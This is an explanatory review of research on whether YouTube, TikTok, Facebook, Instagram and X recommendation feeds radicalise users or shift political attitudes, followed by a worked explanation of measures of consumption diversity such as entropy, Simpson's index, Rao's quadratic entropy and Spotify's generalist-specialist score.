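There was much less evidence of a rabbit hole. As the sock puppets followed recommendations, the average slant of the very-right videos shown to very-right puppets rose from 0.77 to 0.79, and that of the very-left videos shown to very-left puppets went from −0.75 to −0.79. However, the number of very-right videos shown to very-right puppets grew by 37%, while very-left puppets saw no similar growth.

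The slant score is a weak measure of extremity because it depends on who shares a video, not on what the video contains. A dull speech shared only by conservatives would score higher than a conspiracy video shared by both sides. So Haroon and colleagues also checked recommendations against lists of 4,150 "problematic" channels. These included QAnon and white identity channels, but also the Intellectual Dark Web and some socialist and religious conservative channels. Videos from the listed channels rose from 1.2% of recommendations at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth.

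Even so, 36% of the sock puppets were shown at least one such recommendation. Small chances add up over many recommendations. If each of 20 recommendations has a 2% chance of being problematic, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Whether that is alarming depends on whether people click on problematic recommendations, and these sock puppets followed every suggestion.

In their 2022 preprint of the same audit, Haroon and colleagues concluded that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content", based on shifts from 0.78 to 0.83 on the right and from −0.80 to −0.86 on the left. The published version reports somewhat smaller shifts and describes them as substantively small.

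### Recommendations that real people followed

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) studied 1,181 Americans who used a browser extension between July and December 2020. The extension recorded the YouTube videos they watched, the recommendations shown beside those videos, and whether they subscribed to the channels they were watching.

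The researchers used expert lists to identify "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised, and "extremist" channels, such as those run by white supremacists. Only 15% of participants watched anything from an alternative channel, and 6% from an extremist one. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels.

Chen and colleagues then counted rabbit holes by applying four conditions, one after another.

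| Condition, added to those above it | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the one they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

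Only 1% of participants followed such a path to an extremist channel. Subscribers to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of views of extremist channels. About half of those views came from links outside YouTube, which is not much higher than the 42% for mainstream news channels.

The recommender did help existing viewers of extremist videos find more of them. When participants watched an extremist video, about 41% of the recommendations beside it were for other extremist videos. Such recommendations were very rare beside mainstream news videos.

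The four conditions are strict, and Chen and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound. If someone discovers an extremist channel through a recommendation and subscribes, only the discovery counts as a rabbit hole, even if they watch the channel for years. Someone who made that discovery in 2017 would appear in the 2020 data only as an existing subscriber. Even 3% would be many people on a platform of YouTube's size, for example three million out of 100 million viewers.

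Participants' earlier attitudes do suggest that many were already receptive. Those who gave more hostile answers about women in a 2018 survey spent much more time on both kinds of channel in 2020. That makes a sudden conversion in 2020 unlikely, but YouTube could have influenced those attitudes before 2018.

### Why audits and viewing records disagree

*Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of 23 studies, did not pool their results because the designs and outcome measures varied too much. One disagreement follows the choice of method. Studies that use automated viewers tend to find that recommendations lead towards extreme videos, while studies of real viewing records suggest that people mostly reach those videos in other ways.

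Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, offer an explanation, which is that real viewers ignore most of what YouTube recommends. Suppose YouTube shows a centrist viewer 20 videos, three of them from the far right. A sock puppet that picks at random will choose a far-right video 15% of the time. If the viewer finds each far-right video only a twentieth as appealing as each of the others, the chance that they will choose one is

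(3 × 0.05) / (3 × 0.05 + 17 × 1) ≈ 0.9%

An audit would find the 15%, and the viewer's history would show the 0.9%. If the recommender learns from the viewer's choices, it may also stop offering the far-right videos.

A model built to study whether video recommenders lead viewers to extreme content had 600 users and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. The far-left and far-right videos appealed strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The recommender suggested videos that similar users had watched.

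When simulated users chose videos at random, they saw more and more far-left and far-right videos wherever they started. For those who began with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. When users instead followed their own tastes, they watched extreme videos no more often than if they had chosen from the full catalogue without a recommender, and on average less often.

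In this model, far-right videos spread through recommendations because they are a niche interest, and their politics makes no difference. Random clicking could lead a viewer to videos about Japanese carpentry in the same way.

The researchers describe the model as something like an existence proof, because it shows that one simple set of assumptions can produce both findings. They did not test other settings. The model also keeps every user's tastes fixed, which rules out radicalisation by assumption. In the simulations by Jiang and colleagues in the previous section, clicks could strengthen an interest, so a viewer who began by ignoring far-right videos might stop ignoring them.

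### Comparing viewers with their recommendations

Under the model, YouTube's suggestions could look partisan and still be milder than what committed partisans choose for themselves. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues tested this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), using automated accounts that copied real people.

One experiment used 125 viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users, 93 of them from people who watched far-right channels. For each history, four accounts watched the same 60 videos from it, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then played the next 60 videos the real person had watched. Of the other three, one always played YouTube's top "up next" recommendation, one picked at random from the sidebar recommendations and one picked at random from those on the homepage.

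Suppose the videos a person chooses have an average partisan score of 0.20, and the ones YouTube recommends average 0.12. An ordinary audit would measure only the 0.12, which might suggest that YouTube promotes partisan videos. Comparing the two scores shows that the person's choices are more partisan, on average, than YouTube's recommendations.

The researchers found this particularly for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels, and found little difference for centrist viewers. Each additional far-right video in the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so 30 more would widen it by 0.06 to 0.09, about one standard deviation of the scores (0.08). Tests with heavy viewers of far-left channels gave similar results.

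The researchers also switched accounts from watching far-right videos to watching moderate ones. After about 30 moderate videos, far-right recommendations had almost disappeared from the sidebar, however long the account's far-right viewing history was. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones. Viewers who lose interest in far-right channels can therefore get away from them, but will probably still see some on the homepage.

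Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap between the accounts the viewer's "preference", which is a slight overstatement. Some of the real person's 60 videos were probably recommendations too, and a person can pick the most partisan of 20 suggestions when a random rule would not. The experiment shows that mechanically following YouTube's suggestions leads to milder viewing than these people's actual habits, but not what they would have watched without recommendations or whether earlier recommendations had helped form their tastes.

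### Do slanted recommendations change opinions?

All of these studies measure what people see or watch. Liu and colleagues ran four experiments with 8,883 participants to test whether what people watch changes what they think. They built a website that resembled YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

In three of the experiments, participants watched a video and then chose the next from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for the others the recommendations were evenly split. Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site and answered questions about the policy before and afterwards.

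The slanted recommendations raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. Their effect on opinions was much smaller. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, most differences were too small to distinguish from zero. The exceptions came from one minimum-wage experiment, in which slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. By the study's conversion for the gun control questions, a shift of 0.04 is equivalent to 16% of people moving one step on every question.

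The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole directly by showing participants a fixed sequence of minimum-wage videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increasing extremity made no detectable difference. Moderates' opinions did depend on whether they saw liberal or conservative videos, so the experiment could detect persuasion.

These results count against the idea that YouTube quickly radicalises ordinary viewers, but they provide much less evidence about the people who watch most of the extremist videos. They made up 0.6% of Chen and colleagues' participants. At the same rate, the largest of Liu and colleagues' experiments would have included about 16 of them. For ethical reasons, the researchers also avoided subjects such as white nationalism, which worry critics most. And 23 minutes is short compared with years of watching, although a longer experiment that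 nudged YouTube users towards balanced news did not detectably change attitudes either (covered in a later section).

### YouTube before 2019

In 2019, YouTube announced changes to reduce the spread of videos that come close to breaking its rules. According to Chen and colleagues, the company said these changes halved the watch time that came from recommendations of "borderline content and harmful misinformation". It also reported a 70% fall in watch time from recommendations of channels that viewers did not subscribe to. Chen and colleagues note that nobody had independently checked these figures against viewing data.

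If the figures are roughly right, the critics of 2018 and the auditors of the 2020s could both be correct about YouTube as it was when they examined it. Hosseinmardi and colleagues say testing this would require recreating the old version of YouTube, which they believe is impossible. Researchers have only indirect evidence for the earlier period. Comments up to 2018 show people moving towards the Alt-right, but viewing records from 2016 to 2019 give little sign that recommendations were the main cause.

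Liu and colleagues' experiments partly avoid this difficulty because they used recommendations more one-sided than YouTube's own. If an older version of YouTube was equally one-sided, it probably did not change many people's opinions within half an hour either.

### Short-video feeds

Short-video feeds such as TikTok and YouTube Shorts give viewers less choice, because people watch or skip whatever plays next instead of picking from 20 thumbnails. The amplification paradox depends on people passing over recommendations that do not interest them, which is harder to do before a video starts on these feeds. An automated viewer that accepts every recommendation may therefore imitate users of these feeds more realistically than it imitates people who choose from thumbnails.

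*Normalizing toxicity*, an audit of TikTok published in November 2025, found a much steeper change than any of the YouTube audits. Researchers simulated four types of user and recorded their "For You" pages, TikTok's main feed. After five days, the share of misogynistic videos had risen from 13% to 56%. Early videos often offered sympathy for loneliness or encouraged self-improvement, while later ones expressed anger and blame. The increase was largest for the simulated users designed to be lonely or interested in radical ideas. For the other two types, softer videos had begun to replace openly misogynistic ones by the end of the week.

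The audit used only four simulated users and had no comparison with what similar real people would have watched. Unlike the YouTube study with counterfactual bots, it therefore cannot separate the feed's influence from the interests that the researchers gave their users. The closest test of effects on opinions is Liu and colleagues' fourth experiment, since its participants also had to take the videos in the order they came. But those videos were about the minimum wage, and a lonely teenager may respond differently to a week of videos blaming women.

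## Do the feeds of Facebook, Instagram and X change political attitudes?

Liu and colleagues tested opinions on an imitation of YouTube, but researchers studying Facebook, Instagram and X have changed people's actual feeds for weeks or months and surveyed them before and after. Taking Facebook and Instagram users off the ranked feed did not measurably change their political attitudes, and neither did showing Facebook users less content from like-minded sources. Putting X users on the ranked feed moved their opinions on current issues to the right, but taking others off it did not move theirs to the left. None of these changes had a measurable effect on affective polarisation.

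### Chronological feeds in the 2020 election

Before the 2020 American election, Meta agreed to run experiments on Facebook and Instagram with outside academics. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues showed randomly chosen participants the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual ranking. The experiment lasted three months and included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

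*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the chronological feed increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by more than two-thirds and reduced uncivil content by almost half. Facebook's usual ranking therefore amplified incivility but held back unreliable sources, compared with a chronological feed. People with the chronological feed also spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and more on TikTok and YouTube, where other recommenders chose what they saw.

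Despite these changes, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarisation, polarisation on issues, political knowledge or turnout. A companion experiment removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds and also found no change in political attitudes. It did reduce participants' knowledge of the news, because more of the reshared content came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

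### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

A chronological feed changes many things at once. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tried to change only how much people saw from their own political side. They used a Facebook model that scores each user from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning), and they scored Pages and groups by their audiences. For a conservative participant, they moved everything from conservative friends, Pages and groups down the feed, including holiday photographs, because even non-political posts can carry political cues.

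The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 with 23,377 American adults. The table compares its effect on exposure with the chronological feed's effect.

| Facebook feed | From like-minded sources | From the other side's sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| Like-minded sources moved down | 36.2% | 27.9% |

Posts from sources with no clear leaning replaced most of the lost like-minded posts, rising from 25.6% to 35.9% of the feed. People also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw.

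Nyhan and colleagues measured eight kinds of attitude, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. None changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. If attitudes follow a bell curve, an increase of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The researchers also looked for effects in subgroups, such as people with extreme views or very one-sided feeds. None of the 272 estimates was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

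One proposed explanation is that Facebook shows people little politics. Political posts made up about 7% of what the typical American user saw. On an average day, participants with the usual feed saw 143 like-minded posts and those with the altered feed saw 92. If 7% of the missing 51 posts were political, the experiment removed only three or four political posts a day. Participants also got political information from television, friends and other websites, and many had probably made up their minds about Donald Trump and Joe Biden long before the experiment.

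### Emergency measures during the experiments

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed during the chronological-feed experiment in late 2020, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. The control group therefore used a feed that Meta had altered for an emergency, not quite the usual ranking. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

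In separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. Without a 24% cut, the ranked feed would have had about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76). By this rough calculation, the emergency measures account for nearly half of the difference, but the ranked feed would still have contained less untrustworthy content without them.

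The calculation assumes that the measures caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment. Neither assumption is certain. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and the public knows little about what Meta did or when. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, describes twelve of the measures from a leaked congressional memo that he helped write. One demoted likely hate speech in proportion to the system's confidence, so a post judged 30% likely to break the rules lost 30% of its distribution. Meta withdrew some measures in late November and early December, before the experiment ended, and restored them after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

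Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stood by their process and results, and replied that they had always described the findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had warned in their paper that a different ranking might have produced different results, but readers could not have known from this that the ranking had changed during the study.

The criticism weakens the finding about untrustworthy content more than the finding about attitudes. In another experiment from the same project, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70%. It found no measurable effects on attitudes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such content. The 24% cut is therefore unlikely to have changed the control group's attitudes much. However, the emergency measures also targeted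 hate speech and incitement, which this experiment did not study.

Critics also object to Meta's part in the research. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) notes that 12 of that latest paper's 30 authors are current or former Meta employees and that every measurement relied on Meta's systems. The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to evaluate it, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

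Facebook has also changed a lot since 2020. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that users' reactions to posts from 40 news organisations fell by 78% over those years, then rose again after Meta reversed its policy in 2025. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States that year. The 2020 experiments are therefore better evidence about feeds during that election than about Facebook today.

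### Switching X's ranking on and off

All the Meta experiments took something away from people who already had the ranked feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted independently of X, also tested the effect of giving the ranked feed to people who had been using a chronological one. In 2023, X users could choose between the ranked "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. The researchers paid American users to use one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 people completed the study.

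Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could test the effect of switching in each direction. They compared people who switched feeds with those who stayed, separately for the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed and the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations. For the four opinion measures, positive numbers mean more conservative or pro-Kremlin answers.

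| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Opposition to the criminal investigations into Trump | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news opinions combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Engagement | 0.14 | −0.06 |

Switching the ranking on had a statistically significant effect on engagement and on all four opinion measures. For example, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The combined effect of 0.12 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be quite small. Switching the ranking off had no significant effects. A small sample doesn't explain this well, because this test had three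 times as many people as the test of switching it on.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for some participants. In the ranked feed, 34% of political posts were conservative, against 31% in the chronological feed. The ranked feed also had more posts from political activists and less than half as many from news organisations. People who switched to the ranked feed started following some of the accounts it showed them. By the end of the study, 11.7% of them followed at least one conservative account, against 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

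Following an account also changes the chronological feed. If users newly switched to the ranked feed had gone back to the chronological one, conservative accounts would have supplied 60% more of the posts than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Long-standing users of the ranked feed had presumably built up such follows over years, and they kept them when the experiment moved them to the chronological feed.

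But the experiment did not test persistence directly, which would have meant switching the ranking on for some people, then off, and surveying them again. The people who started on the chronological feed had also chosen to leave X's default. They were slightly older and more educated than those who started on the default feed, and they used X more for news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for these differences, but they could not rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish for control.

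The direction of the effect may also be specific to X in 2023. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argued that the ranking promoted the most engaging content, which on X that summer happened to be conservative. The same kind of ranking could move opinion to the left on a platform where the most engaging activists were left-wing.

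### A shift to the right and polarisation

A population can move in one direction without becoming more polarised. Suppose four voters are at 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a scale from left (0) to right (10), and the first two support one party and the last two the other. The average positions of the two parties' supporters are 3 and 7, which are 4 points apart.

| What happens | New positions | Average of all four | Distance between the parties |
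| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone moves right by 1 | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Only the right-hand pair moves right by 1 | 2, 4, 7, 9 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Each pair moves outwards by 1 | 1, 3, 7, 9 | 5 | 6 |

In the first case opinion shifts without polarising, while in the third the groups move apart with no overall shift. The result for X may be closest to the second case. When Gauthier and colleagues split their sample by party, Republicans and Independents seemed to account for the whole effect, and Democrats' views hardly changed. If so, the ranking moved the two parties' supporters further apart on these issues, which is ideological polarisation. However, the sample was too small to test this reliably, and none of the study's main measures was a distance between the parties.

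Affective polarisation did not change in either test. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues shift more easily than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change. The length of the tests may not be the only reason, since a shorter trial (described in a later section) did change feelings about the other party by moving hostile posts up or down within X's feed.

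### Perhaps feeds have little effect

The simplest explanation for the null results is that feeds barely affect political attitudes. This explanation has good support for Facebook in 2020. Several large experiments changed feeds in different ways, and each altered what people saw, but none detected a change in political attitudes. The estimates were also precise. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, which is also the size of the combined effect on X, so an effect much larger than X's would probably have been detected.

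Applied to feeds in general, this claim conflicts with the result from X. Differences between the two platforms could explain the conflict. About half of the posts in X's ranked feed were political, far more than on Facebook, and X showed people posts from accounts they didn't follow. Politics may take up too little of Facebook to affect attitudes much. But the Meta experiments tested only the removal of the ranking or of certain content, and Nyhan and colleagues warn that adding like-minded content might polarise people more than removing it depolarises them.

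### Effects may outlast the feed that caused them

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) criticises these experiments by comparing them to asking long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. The users would still speak the language, but that would not show that the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, someone whose opinions formed over ten years on Facebook may keep them through three months of a different feed.

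This explanation predicts the asymmetric result on X, and the accounts that users follow are a plausible mechanism. A 2018 experiment described by Gauthier and colleagues complicates the explanation. Paying people to deactivate their Facebook accounts reduced their political polarisation, so at least some effects of social media can be reversed within weeks. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this fits their mechanism, because people who leave a platform also stop seeing the accounts they follow there.

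Persistence helps to explain why opinions on issues did not move back, but it does little to explain why affective polarisation did not change. If X's ranking made people dislike the other party and that dislike then persisted, switching the ranking on should have raised affective polarisation among people who had been using the chronological feed. It did not, at least within seven weeks.

### Effects on a whole population

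The third possibility is that a feed changes attitudes mainly when everyone uses it. In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026), Felton calls changing one person's use a local intervention and changing everyone's use a global one. The paper is about teenagers' mental health, but local interventions have the same limitation in studies of political attitudes. A teenager who quits social media still goes to school with classmates who use it, and a Facebook user with a chronological feed still lives among people with ranked feeds.

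To see why the experiments miss this, write A(own feed, others' feeds) for the average thermometer gap, which depends both on a person's own feed and on everyone else's. Suppose that

A(ranked, ranked) = 50

A(chronological, ranked) = 49

A(chronological, chronological) = 40

An experiment that switches scattered individuals to the chronological feed compares the first two numbers and finds an effect of 50 − 49 = 1, whereas the effect of the ranking on society is 50 − 40 = 10. The other 9 points come from other people's feeds, for instance because friends become angrier and politicians write for the ranking. Both groups in the experiment are exposed to those friends and politicians, so this part of the effect cancels out when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. Recruiting a million more participants would make the estimate of 1 more precise, but the experiment would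 still not measure the other 9 points.

The participants were scattered among Facebook's users. About half of Nyhan and colleagues' sample, or 11,700 people, had the altered feed. This was about one in 20,000 of the 231 million people in the United States who used Facebook every month at the time. If participants were spread evenly, a participant with 300 friends had about a 1.5% chance of having a friend who also had the altered feed.

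Other people's feeds can also affect what a participant sees. If a friend reshares an angry post from a ranked feed, it can appear in the participant's chronological feed too. This makes the two groups' experiences more alike, which tends to shrink even the measured effect on individuals. The experiment on X has the same weaknesses, because most other users stayed on the ranked feed throughout.

Effects that pass between people can be large. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a nationwide Facebook experiment that let users tell their friends they had voted. It produced an estimated 60,000 extra votes among those who saw the message and another 280,000 through their friends. Counting only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the total. Friends can copy the act of voting, but dislike of a party may not spread in the same way.

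Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect experiments on individuals to understate the effects on society in most cases, but they accept that such experiments can also overstate them. For example, people might respond to hostile public debate by leaving it. A null result on individuals is therefore compatible with a large harmful effect on society, no effect, or even a beneficial one.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by assigning whole clusters of connected users, such as towns or online communities, to one feed or the other. Platforms already test some of their own products in this way. The main cost is precision, because people in one cluster tend to resemble each other and each extra person adds less information. A standard formula gives the number of independent participants that a clustered sample is worth:

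effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of people, m is the number in each cluster and ρ is the share of the variation in attitudes that lies between clusters. With 23,000 people in 100 towns and a ρ of just 0.02, the effective sample is 23,000 / (1 + 229 × 0.02), or about 4,100. A clustered experiment as precise as Meta's would need far more people, and probably the platform's cooperation. Even then, a senator who posts for the whole country would write the same posts for both groups of towns.

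## How is the diversity of a person's consumption measured?

A feed could narrow what people read, watch or hear without changing their opinions, so the experiments on attitudes cannot show whether feeds do this. Researchers need to measure consumption diversity instead. They have dozens of measures to choose from, and two reasonable ones can disagree about which of two people has the more diverse consumption. The right measure depends on why variety matters, which for news is partly a political question.

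### Diversity of what, and over what period?

In *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?*, Bengani, Stray and Thorburn (2023) point out that variety could mean a range of sources, viewpoints, topics or formats. *Follow the guides* (2021), a study of music streaming, also looks at how often people replay songs and how popular those songs are.

The result also depends on the period and on whether the researcher records exposure or consumption. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024) gives a breakdown by subject for MSN News in late 2019 and reports the following for sport.

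| Share that was sport | Over six days | On a separate single day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All articles in the dataset | 31.5% | 30.0% |
| Articles shown to readers | 11.6% | 16.3% |
| Articles readers clicked on | 12.5% | 24.6% |

Sport made up nearly a third of the articles in both periods, but its share of clicks was twice as high on the single day as in the other period. A researcher with only that day's data would greatly overestimate how interested MSN's readers usually were in sport.

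Bengani and colleagues add that there is no agreed baseline for how diverse a feed should be. A diversity score is therefore most useful for comparing, for example, two recommenders, or the same listener's habits in March and in June.

### Counting categories

The simplest measure is the number of categories a person consumed. Dividing it by the number of categories available gives category coverage. Both measures count a genre played once the same as one played a thousand times.

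Shannon entropy also accounts for how evenly a person spreads their consumption:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ)

Here p₁ to pₖ are the shares of consumption in each of k categories, and the result is in bits. Suppose listener P splits their plays 50%, 25% and 25% over three genres, and a friend has to identify the genre of a random play by asking yes-or-no questions. The friend should ask about the most-played genre first. Half the time the answer is yes, and otherwise one more question identifies the genre. The average is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 questions, which matches P's entropy of 1.5 bits.

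Entropy in bits is hard to picture, so researchers often convert it into an effective number of categories, 2^H, which is the number of equally used categories that would give the same entropy. P's effective number is 2^1.5, or about 2.8 genres. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) uses an effective number to decide which communities each Reddit user meaningfully takes part in, so that a single comment doesn't count as membership.

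Simpson's index is the probability that two plays chosen at random belong to the same category:

λ = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²

For P this is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.375. Its inverse, 1/λ, is another effective number, here about 2.7. Simpson's index gives rare categories less influence than entropy does. A listener who devotes 90% of their plays to one genre and 1% to each of ten others has played 11 genres, but their effective number of genres is about 1.7 by entropy and 1.2 by Simpson's index.

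*Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) reports that recent studies commonly treat a fall in coverage or entropy over time as a sign of a filter bubble. This is a loose use of the term, because a reader who swaps articles on cooking and cars for politics reads about fewer topics but may encounter more opposing opinions than before.

### Adding the distance between categories

None of these measures takes account of how different the categories are. One that does is the average pairwise distance within a list, also known as intra-list diversity:

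average distance = (sum of the distances between all pairs of items) ÷ (number of pairs)

*Enhancing Recommendation Diversity by Re-ranking with Large Language Models* (2024) lists several ways to define the distance between two items, including how few genres they share, how different their wording is and how differently users rate them. For example, a romantic comedy and a crime comedy have three genres between them and share one, so their distance based on genre is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

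Rao's quadratic entropy, named after the statistician C. R. Rao, combines distances with shares:

Q = the sum of dᵢⱼ × pᵢ × pⱼ over all pairs of categories i and j, counting each pair in both orders

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between categories i and j. The result is the average distance between two plays chosen at random. If any two different categories are a distance of 1 apart, this average equals 1 − λ.

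Suppose P's three genres are classical, hip-hop and country, each at a distance of 0.8 from the other two. Another listener, R, splits their plays evenly over three near-identical kinds of techno, each at a distance of 0.1 from the others. Two randomly chosen plays of P's belong to different genres with probability 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, so Q = 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. For R, the probability is 2/3, so Q = 2/3 × 0.1, or about 0.07.

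| Measure | Listener P | Listener R | More varied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of genres | 3 | 3 | Equal |
| Entropy | 1.5 bits | 1.58 bits | R |
| Effective number (entropy) | 2.8 | 3 | R |
| Effective number (Simpson) | 2.7 | 3 | R |
| Rao's quadratic entropy | 0.5 | 0.07 | P |

R is slightly more varied by entropy, because R's plays are perfectly even, but P is more than seven times as varied by Rao's measure. Most people would probably agree with Rao's measure, but only because they accept the distances it uses. If a techno fan insisted that the three kinds were as different as classical and hip-hop, R would score 0.53, which is higher than P's score.

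*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann et al., 2026) describes these differences with three terms from Andy Stirling. Variety is how many categories there are, balance is how evenly a person uses them, and disparity is how different the categories are from each other. Counting measures variety, entropy adds balance, and Rao's measure adds disparity.

### Rewarding the extremes

Average distance can be higher for a few repeated items than for many different ones. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) compares two ways of placing 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. The average distance between points is 0.91, the highest possible, when four points are in each corner, but only 0.71 when the points are spread evenly over the square. If the points were plays and the square were a map of music, someone who played four songs four times each would count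 as more diverse than someone who played 16 different songs from all over the map.

Rao's measure has the same weakness, which matters for political news. Suppose left-wing and right-wing newspapers are a distance of 1 apart, and centrist ones are 0.5 from each. A reader who divides their time equally among all three scores 0.44. Splitting their time equally between only the left-wing and right-wing newspapers raises their score to 0.5, so a recommender that maximised this score would stop recommending the centrist one.

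Mironov and Prokhorenkova proposed three requirements for a good measure. It should rise when the distance between any two items grows, rise when any new item replaces a duplicate, and not jump when distances change slightly. None of the existing measures they examined met all three. They constructed two that did, but both take too long to compute to be practical. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) proposes another measure and tests it against the same requirements. When one of the distances between three points grew, the new measure rose, while the Vendi Score, a popular effective number based on similarities, fell.

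Su and colleagues compared 21 measures by building series of datasets, each with 10,000 items, in which only one component (variety, balance or disparity) increased, and checking whether each measure rose too. Average pairwise distance was the most commonly used of the 21, but several others performed better on all three components. Graph entropy, which summarises a network built from the items, performed best overall. These tests used simulated points and Wikipedia texts, so they don't show which measure best describes a person's reading or listening.

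### Spotify's generalist-specialist score

A streaming service that measures diversity by the distances between songs needs a way to calculate the distance between any two songs in a catalogue of millions. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) calculated these distances from more than 850 million playlists, made mostly by users. They used a language-processing method called word2vec, treating each playlist as a document and each song as a word. The method gave every song a position in a "song space", described by 40 numbers, and placed songs that often appear in the same playlists close together.

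The generalist-specialist score measures how tightly a listener's plays cluster in this space. First, it finds the average position of everything the person played, counting a song once for each play. It then takes the cosine of the angle between each song and that average, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The score is the average cosine over all plays:

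GS = (w₁ cos θ₁ + w₂ cos θ₂ + … + wₙ cos θₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here wⱼ is the number of times the person played song j and θⱼ is the angle between that song and the average. The score falls as diversity rises, so generalists score lower than specialists.

Anderson and colleagues illustrate the advantage over entropy with two listeners. One plays two Beatles songs equally often, and the other plays a funk song and a Gregorian chant equally often. The song-level entropy is 1 bit for both. If the Beatles songs are 20 degrees apart in the song space and the other two are 90 degrees apart, each song is half that angle from its listener's average, so the scores are cos 10° ≈ 0.98 and cos 45° ≈ 0.71.

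In practice, the choice of measure mattered less than this example suggests. Across Spotify's users, the score had a correlation of −0.77 with the entropy of the genres they played, so users who were generalists by one measure were mostly generalists by the other. Anderson and colleagues expected that using entropy would have given similar results.

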